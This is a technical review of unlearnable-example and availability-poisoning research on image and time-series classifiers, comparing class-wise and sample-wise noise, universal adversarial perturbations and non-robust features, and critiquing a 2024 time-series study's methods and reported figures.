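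Across the 25 kinds of noise in the study, networks that learned the noisy training data faster had lower peak accuracy. A network that finds the shortcut in the first epoch or two has little time to learn from the photographs. By this account, random pixel patterns work poorly at first because convolutional networks learn them more slowly than large blocks of colour.

Early stopping requires some clean images for validation. If the validation images carry the same patterns as the training images, the shortcut works on them too, and the model's accuracy on them won't show when its accuracy on clean images peaks. Someone who scraped everything from one protected source might not have any clean images.

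### What the random patterns imply

Random noise contains nothing learned by a surrogate model, and it barely harms training when each image gets a different pattern. The class-wise patterns must therefore work because they are correlated with the labels.

A network can tell random patterns apart because each has 3,072 values. As with adversarial noise, small contributions that agree in sign add up over that many values, while unrelated ones mostly cancel. The photographs also vary, but *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that with enough pixels or a high enough cap, class-wise random noise makes the perturbed images linearly separable, meaning a linear classifier can sort them by label without error. It finds that a cap of 8/255 is enough for CIFAR-10.

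Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues ran another comparison in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023). The next table shows their final accuracies beside those of Huang's and Tao's teams, all for ResNet-18 with a cap of 8/255.

| Noise on the training images | Huang and colleagues | Tao and colleagues | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, class-wise | – | 10.12% | 10.03% |
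| Error-maximizing, class-wise | – | 9.40% | – |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 16.42% | 13.58% | 14.49% |
| Error-maximizing, sample-wise | – | 15.70% | 7.96% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 19.93% | 61.35% | 24.56% |

In every study that tested both, class-wise random noise led to lower final accuracy than class-wise error-minimizing noise. All the class-wise results are within seven percentage points of the 10% expected from guessing, while the sample-wise results range from 7.96% to 61.35%. Optimization evidently matters a great deal when each image has its own noise, but it has very little effect on final accuracy when all images in a class share one pattern.

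Two further tests by Huang and colleagues support the same conclusion. In the first, they computed class-wise error-minimizing patterns on ImageNet and added them to roughly matching CIFAR-10 classes, such as the zebra pattern to horses and the ox pattern to deer. Accuracy fell to around 10% on three types of network, although the networks learned some useful features in the first epoch. A pattern can thus protect a class well even if it suits that class poorly, provided that every image in the class carries it. In the second test, they made two patterns for each class and gave each image one of them at random. Accuracy rose from 16.42% to 25.41%, which suggests that loosening the link between pattern and label weakens the protection somewhat.

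### The hidden link in sample-wise noise

Sample-wise noise seems to be an exception. Huang and colleagues wrote that it has no explicit correlation with the label, and they attributed its success to models learning nothing from examples on which their error is already low.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that the correlation between noise and label exists but is hard to see. They trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its noise alone. It reached 100% training accuracy on sample-wise error-minimizing noise, compared with 49.9% on clean images. On the error-maximizing noise of Fowl and colleagues, it reached 91.5% for the untargeted version and 100% for the targeted one. Although the noise differs from image to image, noise from the same class has enough in common for a linear classifier to recognise it.

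They then tested whether such a link is enough by making noise without any surrogate. For each class, they picked a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew a point near it for each image, and enlarged each coordinate into an 8-by-8-pixel block. This noise reduced accuracy to 13.54%. They used an L2 cap of about 1.3, so individual values could exceed 8/255. Making the noise took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise. Without the blocks, it failed because random cropping and flipping during training disturbed the patterns. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on this result and computes its noise using only linear classifiers.

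The link between noise and label can also be nonlinear. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) starts from random values and computes each further value as a weighted sum of its eight neighbours in a 3 by 3 window. Each class has its own weights, so images of one class have different noise that follows the same rule. A linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of this noise, yet the noise reduced clean test accuracy to 13.77%. Convolutional networks are built from small filters, which can detect each rule perfectly. In all these methods, the network can easily work out the label from the noise.

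### What optimization adds

Final accuracy does not show one advantage of error-minimizing noise. A network that scores 10% on clean images may still have learned to recognise edges, fur or wheels, with only its last layer relying on the shortcut. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's last layer and training only the new layer on 5,000 clean images. They repeated this with the network from each epoch and recorded the best result.

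An untrained network reached 35.97% in this test. Networks trained on class-wise random noise reached 66.79%, so they had learned a good deal from the photographs, mostly in the first few epochs. Networks trained on class-wise error-minimizing noise reached 34.09%, so they had learned nothing the test could detect. Error-minimizing noise is therefore far better at keeping useful features out of the network, even though the two kinds of noise are almost equally good by final accuracy. Sample-wise error-maximizing noise did worst of the methods that optimize noise, with 69.99%, probably because it contains real features of other classes. The comparison doesn't include class-wise UAPs.

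The choice between random and optimized patterns therefore depends on whom the owner wants to guard against. Random class-wise patterns take almost no computation to make, and on many networks they work against someone who trains a classifier on the images and uses it unchanged. They are much weaker against someone who stops training early or has a few thousand clean images.

### Raising and lowering the loss under equal conditions

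Huang's experiment can't isolate the effect of maximizing rather than minimizing the loss. The team computed the UAP-based patterns on a surrogate that had finished training, but computed the error-minimizing ones while the surrogate was still training. The two procedures also take different kinds of steps.

Tao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by computing class-wise patterns of both kinds with gradient steps on the same trained network. One set pushes each class towards a fixed wrong class, and the other makes the network more confident of the correct class. Training on the first gave 9.40% accuracy, and on the second 13.58%. These are single runs, so differences of a few points may not mean much. The choice between these objectives seems to have little effect on final accuracy with one pattern per class, but it has a large effect with one pattern per image, where the accuracies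 were 15.70% and 61.35%.

The same paper uses a simple model to explain why raising the loss could do more damage. Each example has a label of −1 or +1, one strong feature whose average equals the label, and many weak features whose average is 0.01 times the label. All features have a standard deviation of 1. Noise of size 0.02 can reverse the weak features, so that they average −0.01 times the label, which raises the loss of a model trained on clean data. Noise of the same size can instead exaggerate them to an average of 0.03 times the label, which lowers that loss.

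With 30,000 weak features, the best rule for clean data misclassifies 2.3% of clean examples. The best rule for the exaggerated data still misclassifies only 2.9%, because it relies too much on the weak features but links them to the correct classes. The best rule for the reversed data misclassifies 84%, because it links all 30,000 weak features to the wrong classes. This fits the sample-wise results and shows how accuracy can fall below chance.

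The model doesn't fit the class-wise results. Its noise depends only on the label, as class-wise noise does, and the loss-lowering version is nearly harmless. But real networks trained on images with class-wise loss-lowering noise reached only 13.58% accuracy. The model assumes a learner that finds the best possible rule, whereas a real network may learn only the shortcut from noise to label.

### Correcting the verdict on error-maximizing noise

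Huang and colleagues concluded that sample-wise error-maximizing noise cannot stop a network from learning. A few months later, Fowl and colleagues measured 6.25% accuracy with untargeted noise, which disproves this as a general claim. Noise aimed at a fixed wrong class for each true class gave 7.25%, so the choice made little difference on CIFAR-10 at a cap of 8/255. The choice mattered more at half that cap, where accuracy was 23.79% with targeted noise and 40.14% with untargeted noise.

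The usual explanation, which *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* still gives, is the number of PGD steps. More steps help, but the step count is probably only part of the explanation. In the 2022 re-test, targeted noise made with just ten steps brought final accuracy down to 61.84%, so one would expect visible harm from the 20 steps that Huang's team used.

Luck may have improved the figures Fowl and colleagues report for untargeted noise, which they say come from one of their better batches. They describe this noise as unstable, with some batches working much worse than others depending on the starting point. They suggest that the starting point affects which wrong classes the images move towards. The noise's effectiveness also depends on the surrogate. Noise computed on an adversarially trained surrogate left 81.79% accuracy, probably because such networks rely on features that small changes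 can't easily imitate.

How often an attack fools trained networks is a poor predictor of how well it spoils training. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* measured this fooling rate for several kinds of error-maximizing noise on four trained networks. Noise from 250 steps of PGD fooled them on 91.70% of images on average, and training on images with that noise gave a final accuracy of 8.15%. An attack that also shifts colours and slightly bends the image fooled them on 91.13%, but gave a final accuracy of 80.00%. A UAP with a high fooling rate could likewise protect data well or badly.

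### Protecting only part of the data

All the results so far are for the case where the owner protects every training image. Huang and colleagues also protected a random share of the images and left the rest clean. They compared networks trained on the mixture with networks trained on the clean images alone.

| Share protected | Clean images alone | With sample-wise protected images | With class-wise protected images |
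|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 100% | – | 19.93% | 16.42% |

With 80% of the images protected, accuracy was still about 87%. Most of that came from the clean 20%, since training on those images alone gave 84.30%. This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to stop a company from building a good classifier, because the company needs only a modest supply of clean images from elsewhere.

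The result is better but not perfect for an owner who only wants to avoid contributing. If the other 80% of the images had been clean too, accuracy would have risen from 84.30% to 94.95%. The protected images raised it by 2.55 to 2.93 points, roughly a quarter as much. Other teams found smaller gains at the same share. For error-minimizing noise, Yu and colleagues measured 86.5% without the protected images and 86.8% with them. For error-maximizing noise, Fowl and colleagues measured 87.90% and 88.23%. When only a tenth of the images were clean, the gains were larger for both kinds of noise, at about three points.

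Protecting every image of a single class works much better than protecting the same number of images at random. Huang's team added error-minimizing noise to all the bird images and left the other nine classes clean. With the class-wise pattern, the network misclassified almost all clean test images of birds but still recognised the other classes. Yu and colleagues repeated this with one randomly chosen class and measured 2.4% accuracy on that class and 94.6% on the rest. The network has no clean images of the protected class to learn from, and clean images of other classes don't help it recognise that class. Random protection leaves clean examples of every class.

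Huang and colleagues also tested networks trained on mixtures of clean and protected images. They added the pattern of one class to clean test images of other classes and counted how often the network switched to the pattern's class. When 20% of the training images had UAP-based patterns, the network switched more than 75% of the time. Random and error-minimizing patterns had to be on at least 80% of the training images to reach a similar rate. The researchers suggest that error-maximizing noise makes images hard to classify, which makes the network focus more on them during training and memorize more of the noise.

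## How much a network can learn from universal perturbations

According to Fowl and colleagues, error-maximizing noise spoils training because it contains real features of the wrong class, which a new network learns under the wrong label. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested whether UAPs also contain such features. They found that a network can learn something about ordinary photographs from UAPs alone, but far less than from perturbations made for single images.

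### Features that a small change can reverse

The test builds on a theory of adversarial examples by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Take two classes with labels y = −1 and y = +1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some ρ > 0

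average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ.

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image, so that for some γ > 0

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A non-robust feature is useful, because it correlates with the label, but not robustly useful, because a perturbation within the cap can reverse that correlation. Suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.8 for one feature and 0.3 for another, and a perturbation within the cap can move either by 0.5. In the worst case, the first falls to 0.3 and still predicts the label, but the second is non-robust because it falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong class.

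Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features, because both help to lower the loss. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations often work by reversing non-robust features. That would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features.

### Training on randomly labelled images

If a perturbation towards "truck" contains real truck features, a network should be able to learn about trucks from it, even when the photograph underneath shows a dog. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

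1. Give each training image a random target label, unrelated to its true one.
2. Add a perturbation that makes a trained network assign the target label.
3. Replace the true label with the target label.
4. Train a new network on these pairs.
5. Measure its accuracy on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The labels in the new training set look random to a person, and only the perturbations predict them. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, a network trained on this set to choose among ten classes should score about 10%. On CIFAR-10, the trained network scored 63.3%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured 62.0%.

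Park and colleagues ran the same test with UAPs in step 2. They mainly used ImageNet-M10, a subset of ImageNet with ten broad classes, such as dog, bird, car and fungus, each combining six original ImageNet classes. For a given target label, they used mini-batch PGD to find one pattern that lowers the loss for that label over many images. They capped the pattern's L2 norm at 6.0, or about 4/255 per value if the noise is spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image.

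UAPs don't work on every image, so the researchers kept only the images that the trained network assigned to the target class. They shrank the comparison set of single-image perturbations to the same size. For both sets, they tried several training settings and reported the best test accuracy.

| Dataset | Cap | Single-image perturbations | UAPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10 | L2, 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
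| ImageNet-M10 | L∞, 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The gap is large in all three settings. Park and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 with random, fixed features gets more than 30%, so the UAP results are low even by a modest standard.

These accuracies are still above chance, but not necessarily because of non-robust features. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift the feature slightly towards the target label, and a network might learn from many such shifts. To test this, the researchers replaced the random targets with fixed ones, so that every image of a class received the pattern and label of the next class. The robust features in the photographs now consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy under the L∞ cap fell from 26.5% to at most 19.1%, still well above the 10% expected by chance.

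They also trained linear classifiers on the UAP images, using features from pretrained networks. Features from an ordinary network gave 36.9%, and features from an adversarially trained network, which relies more on robust features, gave 22.3%. Robust features therefore probably explain only part of the result. In a third check, enlarging a UAP made ordinary networks respond more strongly, while an adversarially trained network did not respond at any size.

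All these UAPs are targeted at a chosen label. Untargeted UAPs tend to push most images towards one common label, so Park and colleagues expect them to behave similarly, but did not test this.

### From one image to many

Park and colleagues tested cases between a perturbation made for one image and a UAP. They computed patterns that each had to work on a small group of images, then repeated the random-label test.

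| Images each pattern must fool | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Percentage points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Most of the drop occurs by 32 images, a tiny fraction of the number a UAP normally has to cover. The exact steps are less reliable because the researchers used a single training setting for the shared patterns here. That may be why 256 images gave 19.1% rather than the 23.2% in the main experiment. The figure for one image matches the tuned result, so some of the drop from one image to two could also come from tuning.

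Having to work on several images must change what a perturbation contains, beyond making each image's share of the cap smaller. Park and colleagues tested the effect of a smaller share by halving the cap for single-image perturbations from 6.0 to 3.0, as if two images split it equally. Accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than before. This is a demanding test, because two perpendicular perturbations of length 4.2 fit into a sum of length 6, so each image's share could be larger than 3.0.

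Computing each UAP on more similar images improves accuracy only slightly. Using images from a single class raised it from 23.2% to 23.9%, and using images from a single subclass, such as terriers, raised it to 27.1%.

Lack of variety is another possible explanation, but using more UAPs, or more varied ones, improved accuracy only slightly. UAPs for the same target look much alike even when the search starts from different points, so a new network may see near-copies of a few patterns towards "bird" rather than the thousands of different perturbations it would see if each image had its own. Park and colleagues instead suggest that a shared pattern has to interact with different non-robust features in different images. This agrees with Mummadi and colleagues' point that a universal perturbation can't target the features of a particular photograph.

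The patterns become easier for people to recognise as they become less useful for training. UAPs targeting the class "bird" contain faint bird heads, while single-image perturbations look like static. When the researchers cut random patches out of UAPs and tested each one, the patches that best fooled the network also looked most like the target class. These shapes became clear only in patterns computed on about 64 images or more, which had lost most of the signal useful for training.

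### Other networks and other positions

If UAPs make less use of features that networks share, they should also transfer less well. Park and colleagues computed both kinds of perturbation on one ResNet-18 and tested them on a second ResNet-18 and on VGG-16. They counted only images that had fooled the first network, so that the UAPs' lower success rate on it would not distort the comparison. UAPs pushed fewer of these images to the target label on both new networks, for every target class.

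This is a stricter measure than the 2017 transfer rates, which counted any change of label. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed a UAP on ResNet-152 that moved 70.20% of images to the label "sea lion". On VGG-16, it changed the label of 55.05% of images but moved only 1.63% to "sea lion", which was the highest targeted rate between different network families. Between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, the targeted rate was 13.69% in one direction and 44.53% in the other.

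So a pattern can disrupt a network without containing anything that network recognizes as the target. In an extreme case, Crawford and colleagues optimized single-image perturbations to fool one network while leaving the predictions of four similarly trained networks unchanged. In the random-label test, these perturbations gave 11.3% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for ordinary ones. They fooled the original network almost entirely through weaknesses specific to it.

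Crawford and colleagues found that such weaknesses matter most under tight caps. With a cap of 1/255, 64.3% of successful PGD perturbations barely changed the average output of the other networks, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255, the usual cap for data protection. They didn't test UAPs, but UAPs transfer poorly, as one would expect if UAPs relied more on the peculiarities of one network.

UAPs tolerate changes in position better than single-image perturbations do. Park and colleagues shifted perturbations across 256 test images, wrapping them around at the edges. Single-image perturbations fell to chance level when shifted more than eight pixels, while UAPs kept some of their effect. This is to be expected, because a UAP should work on both a photograph and a shifted copy of it, and for a network that is largely insensitive to position, shifting the photograph one way is much like shifting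 the perturbation the other way.

Tolerance to shifts probably gives little advantage in protecting photographs from training, because the random crops usually used in training move a photograph and its noise together. Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to images that already carried single-image perturbations, and 95.1% kept the target label. Tolerance to shifts would matter more for data such as recordings, where the noise and the data can become misaligned.

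### Patterns that dominate the photograph

Zhang and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that UAPs contain dominant features and photographs behave like noise to them. They run a network on a photograph alone, on a perturbation alone and on the two added together, and each time record the scores it gives to all classes before it converts them to probabilities. They then calculate how closely the photograph's scores and the perturbation's scores each correlate with the scores for the sum, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none.

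In an example with two photographs, the correlations were 0.88 for the first and 0.19 for the second, and the network gave their sum the same label as the first. In a test on 1,000 pairs, the label of the sum matched that of one of the two photographs in 445 pairs, and the higher correlation identified the matching photograph in 96% of those.

When a photograph carried a UAP targeting "sea lion", the network's scores followed its scores for the UAP alone and were almost unrelated to its scores for the photograph alone. An untargeted UAP also dominated, though less strongly. With single-image perturbations, the photograph influenced the scores more than the perturbation did, even though the network mislabelled the result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that single-image perturbations form features only in combination with their photograph, while a UAP has features of its own. They also found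 that targeted UAPs computed from unrelated photo collections worked almost as well as those computed from ImageNet, as one would expect if the photographs serve mainly as background. In a later survey, Zhang and colleagues attribute the dominance of such small patterns to networks' high sensitivity to rapid changes from pixel to pixel.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different networks. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly a trained network responds to a pattern made to exploit it, while Park and colleagues measured what a new network learns from such patterns. A faint bird head repeated across a dataset may strongly activate the bird features of a network that has already learned them. But a new network only has to learn to detect that particular shape, which does little to help it recognize ordinary birds.

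### Random labels and true ones

The weak signal in UAPs could help a data owner. If each class carries its own UAP and a network relies on these patterns, the network should learn little that works on clean data. By the same reasoning, single-image perturbations look like a poor choice because a network can learn so much from them.

But that learning helps only when the labels match the perturbations, and a data owner keeps the images' true labels. When Fowl and colleagues trained a network on images with single-image perturbations and true labels, it classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise. A strong signal that doesn't match the label can thus protect data at least as well as a weak one. Tao and colleagues, who also kept the true labels, got similarly low accuracy from class-wise UAPs and single-image perturbations.

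The random-label test therefore can't show which of the two kinds of noise protects data better. Protection also requires the network to neglect the photograph even though the photograph and a class-wise pattern both predict the true label. The test doesn't measure this, because the photograph doesn't help predict a random label and the network has to learn from the perturbation.

The test is even less informative about a UAP in the strict sense. Park and colleagues used different patterns for different target labels, so the pattern on an image identified its label. A single pattern on every image would carry no information about the labels, so the random-label test would give chance accuracy however many real features that pattern contained. The dominance that Zhang and colleagues measured also does not show that a network trained on images with such a pattern would learn little from the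 photographs, because their networks had never trained on the pattern.

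## The 2024 comparison on time series

Huang's team worked only with images. Three of its members later joined Yujing Jiang to extend error-minimizing noise to time series, and they used a UAP as one of two baselines. *Unlearnable Examples For Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the UAP lowered clean test accuracy by an average of 56.84 percentage points. Their own noise lowered it by 76.68 points under the same cap and in the same places. Both drops are surprisingly large, and the paper omits some of the details needed to explain them.

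The intended user is someone whose recordings will end up in a larger dataset. They know roughly what the dataset is for and what type of network will be trained on it, but not the training settings, and they can alter only their own data. The experiments seem to test an easier case, in which every training series carries noise. With images, a network trained on a mixture of clean and protected examples kept most of its accuracy.

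### Marking the part to protect

The method's new feature is a control vector, a row of zeros and ones as long as the series, with a 1 at each moment to protect. Multiplying the noise by the control vector, value by value, removes the noise at every other moment. For a series of six values with control vector v = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and noise δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1), the noise added is δ ⊙ v = (0, 0, 0.3, −0.1, 0, 0).

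Jiang and colleagues give the example of a recorded conversation in which only one speaker wants protection. The owner marks only that person's turns. The method therefore aims to stop a network from learning anything from the marked parts while letting it learn normally from the rest.

The researchers designed the method for recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time and passes a summary of what it has processed so far, called the hidden state, to the next step. A change at one step can therefore affect everything that follows. To compute noise, the method has to trace the loss back through all these steps, a procedure called backpropagation through time.

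### Matching the loss of a missing segment

Huang's method looks for noise that brings the training loss as close to zero as possible. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a straightforward baseline and then replace it with a different objective:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δᵢ of | L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ ⊙ vᵢ, yᵢ) − α · L(θ, xᵢ ⊙ (1 − vᵢ), yᵢ) | ].

The first loss is for the series with noise on the marked segments, and the second is for the same series with those segments set to zero. The weight α was 1 in the experiments, so the best noise makes the two losses equal. The idea is that the network gains nothing from a noisy segment if its loss is no lower than when the segment is missing.

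Suppose the surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the full series, for a loss of 0.05, and 0.6 when the segment is missing, for a loss of 0.51. The noise then has to raise the loss to 0.51. The researchers call their noise error-minimizing, but this objective raises the loss whenever the segment helps the surrogate predict the correct label.

When the control vector marks the whole series, the second term is the loss on a row of zeros. A network gives the same output for every row of zeros, so with two equally common classes, its average loss on them is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Matching that loss therefore does not drive the loss to zero.

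The formula also has a trivial solution. If a network ignores its input, its loss is the same with the noise as without the segment, so the difference is zero for any noise. The surrogate's five initial epochs of training may keep it from reaching this solution.

### Design and results

The classifier has three recurrent layers of 64 units each. After the five initial epochs, the researchers trained the surrogate for 50 more and used its final state to generate the noise. They capped the noise at 5% of each series' largest absolute value and added it to 20%, 50% or 100% of each series, in segments a tenth of the series long. They chose the positions at random for every series, so the positions are independent of the label.

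One baseline was masking, which hides five such segments, or half of each series. The other was the UAP, applied to the same segments as the masking and under the same 5% cap. These controls rule out a higher cap or wider coverage as the reason the new noise did more damage than the UAP.

The ten datasets come from two public collections. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) lists class counts, which matter for interpreting the results, for the collection that supplied the four datasets with several variables. The table shows three of those datasets with either two or eight classes, one with ten, and BirdChicken, which contains outlines of birds and chickens converted into series. Accuracies are in per cent.

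| Dataset | Classes | Clean | Masking, 50% | UAP, 50% | New noise, 20% | New noise, 50% | New noise, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdChicken | 2 | 96.0 | 80.9 | 39.1 | 19.3 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| ECG (heart recordings) | 2 | 87.4 | 74.2 | 20.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| NetFlow (network traffic) | 2 | 89.4 | 78.5 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| UWave (hand gestures) | 8 | 93.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
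| ArabicDigits (spoken digits) | 10 | 99.4 | 83.0 | 26.1 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Average of all ten datasets | – | 84.3 | 70.2 | 27.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

The average drop was 14.18 points for masking and 56.84 for the UAP. For the new noise, it was 72.18 points at 20% coverage, 76.68 at 50% and 79.73 at 100%. The new noise at 20% coverage caused a larger drop than the UAP at 50% on every dataset. The smallest gap was 4.1 points, on Haptics, and the largest was 24.7, on ECG5000.

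Comparing the noise with masking tests whether the noise meets its objective. If a noisy segment were equivalent to a missing one, adding noise to half of each series should give about the same accuracy as masking half of it. Accuracy was 70.2% with masking and 7.7% with noise. Even with noise on only 20% of each series, accuracy averaged 12.2%. The noise is therefore very effective at spoiling training but doesn't achieve the second aim, since the network learns little from the unaltered parts. In the conversation example, protecting one speaker would probably spoil the recording for anyone with permission to learn from the others.

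Jiang and colleagues note that the new noise works better on series with several variables, and suggest that it can cover both obvious and subtle features there. The UAP also worked better on these series, so an explanation specific to the new noise is doubtful. The UAP lowered accuracy by an average of 48.0 points on the six single-variable datasets and 70.1 points on the four with several variables. The new noise at 50% coverage lowered it by 69.8 and 87.1 points, respectively. Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which averaged 79.0% on the six datasets and 92.4% on the four, and so had further to fall on the four.

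The cap could also contribute. The paper doesn't say whether the maximum that sets the cap is taken over all variables of a series together. If it is, and one variable peaks at 100 while another peaks at 2, the cap is 5 and the noise can swamp the second variable.

All ten clean accuracies in the 2024 paper match, to the decimal, figures that the same four researchers published in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022). The earlier paper tested three types of network on the same datasets, and the matching figures are for a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along a series and has no recurrent layers. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely. Either the researchers reused the old figures, or the 2024 paper did not use the recurrent networks it describes.

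If the clean figures do come from a different network, the reported drops are slightly wrong. The 2022 paper's recurrent network averaged 82.5% on these datasets, compared with 84.3% for the convolutional one, so the average drops would shrink by about two points. The ranking of the noises would stay the same, because every drop uses the same clean figure.

### How loud a 5% cap is

The cap is easier to compare with those in audio research after converting it to decibels. Take a sine wave with a peak of A and noise that is always +0.05A or −0.05A. The average square of the wave is A²/2 and that of the noise is 0.0025A², so the ratio is 200 and the SNR is

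10 · log₁₀(200) ≈ 23 dB.

Noise on half of the series has half the energy of noise on all of it, which gives 26 dB, and noise on a fifth gives 30 dB. The formula that compares peaks gives −26 dB for the noise, however much of the series it covers.

The SNR is lower for signals with sharp peaks. If c is the ratio of a signal's peak to its typical (root-mean-square) value, and the noise is at the cap throughout, the SNR is 20 · log₁₀(20/c) dB. A sine wave has c = √2, which again gives 23 dB. A heart recording with tall spikes and quiet stretches between them can have c = 4, which gives 14 dB, and the noise might be easy to see in the quiet stretches.

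The ratio c is simple to find for most of the single-variable datasets. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) report in *The UCR Time Series Archive* that the archive's older series are already rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For these series, c is the largest absolute value in the series.

Relative to the range of the data, the cap is similar to the usual one for images. For a series that swings between −A and A, the cap is 2.5% of the 2A range, compared with 3.1% for the usual image cap of 8/255. Jiang and colleagues call the noise imperceptible but report no test with human observers.

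### What separates the two kinds of noise

The UAP and the new noise have the same cap, but they may differ in at least three other ways:

- The UAP should be a single pattern for all series, whereas the new noise is computed for each one.
- The UAP should raise the loss. The new noise moves the loss towards a target, from above or below.
- Adding a UAP doesn't require knowing a series' label, whereas the new noise depends on it.

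Any of these could explain the gap of nearly 20 points at 50% coverage. The three may not all apply, though, because the paper doesn't describe how the researchers made the UAP. It cites the 2020 generator for attacking speaker recognition and otherwise gives only the cap and the positions. If Jiang and colleagues used that generator, which can produce many different patterns, they could have drawn one for a whole dataset, one for each class or one for each series.

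The random positions also make the noise differ somewhat between series. If the UAP is as long as the series, each series carries a different half of it. If the researchers instead placed one short pattern in every segment, all series share the pattern but not its positions. The cap also varies with each series' maximum, so the pattern's size may vary too.

Three comparisons are missing from the results. Random noise in the same segments would show how much damage any disturbance of that size does to these networks. Class-wise noise would show how much of the effect depends on linking the noise to the label, since that link was enough to bring accuracy close to chance on images. The third is plain error-minimizing noise, which the paper defines as a baseline but doesn't test. Without it, the paper has no evidence that matching the loss of a missing segment works better than Huang's original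 objective.

Dau and colleagues, who maintain the archive behind the six single-variable datasets, anticipated this kind of gap. In their checklist, they ask anyone who credits an improvement to some property of a method to remove that property and show that the results get worse. They believe that many papers using the archive credit the wrong cause. For example, several papers attributed better classification to the way wavelets describe a signal at several scales, but Dau and colleagues obtained the same gain on one dataset just by smoothing the series.

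Under the checklist, researchers should also test on every dataset or explain why they didn't. Jiang and colleagues used six of the archive's 128 datasets and gave no reason. To show how misleading a selection can be, Dau and colleagues invented a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series. It beat the standard method on all 20 datasets they picked, including BirdChicken and Earthquakes, which Jiang and colleagues also used. It won on only 19 of the 85 datasets then available.

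Selection is unlikely to explain the ranking in the 2024 results, though, because the noises rank in the same order on all ten datasets and most of the gaps are large. Small test sets are a greater concern for the exact figures. BirdChicken has 20 training and 20 test series, so a single run can only give a multiple of 5%. A result of 8.8% must be an average over several runs, but the paper doesn't report how many there were or how much they varied. ECG has 100 test series, NetFlow 534, ArabicDigits 2,200 and UWave 4,278, so chance matters much less on those datasets.

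### Why the universal pattern did so much damage

The UAP's average drop of 56.84 points is hard to reconcile with the image results. In universal adversarial training, a network trained with one shared pattern on every CIFAR-10 image lost less than two points of clean accuracy. Time series should also be harder to disturb, because they usually have fewer values. A BirdChicken series has 512 values, only half of which carried the pattern, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

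The team's earlier work makes the result even more surprising. In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, the researchers tried to train networks to choose a particular class whenever a series contained a hidden pattern, called a trigger. They added the trigger to 10% of the training series. Short fixed triggers worked only about half the time, and the researchers suspected that the clean signal drowned them out during training. A fixed pattern repeated along the whole series worked 64% to 81% of the time, but its size was 10% of the range between a series' lowest and highest values. For a series that swings equally far above and below zero, that is four times the 2024 cap.

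Any explanation of the UAP's effect is conjecture without more detail about how the researchers built it. There are several candidates:

- The pattern may have varied by class or by series. It would then have been linked to the label, as the class-wise "universal" patterns of Huang's team were.
- The pattern stayed fixed, unlike the one in universal adversarial training, so the network may have adapted to it as in the earlier example of a common shift.
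- Recurrent networks may accumulate a disturbance. Suppose the hidden state is 0.9 times its previous value plus the new input. A steady disturbance of 0.05 builds up to 0.5, while one that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 never shifts the state by more than about 0.05. A slowly varying pattern could thus have a large effect on a series that itself oscillates quickly.
- Some of the training sets are tiny. A network with only 20 examples has little chance to learn which parts of the input to ignore.

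The results on the two-class datasets favour the first explanation. In the example of the common shift, a shared pattern can at worst move the threshold so far that every clean test example is assigned to the same class, which leaves 50% accuracy when the classes are equally common. BirdChicken has 20 series of each class, yet the network trained with the UAP scored 39.1%. On NetFlow, such a shift could reduce accuracy to 16.7% only if the rarer class made up no more than 16.7% of the test data.

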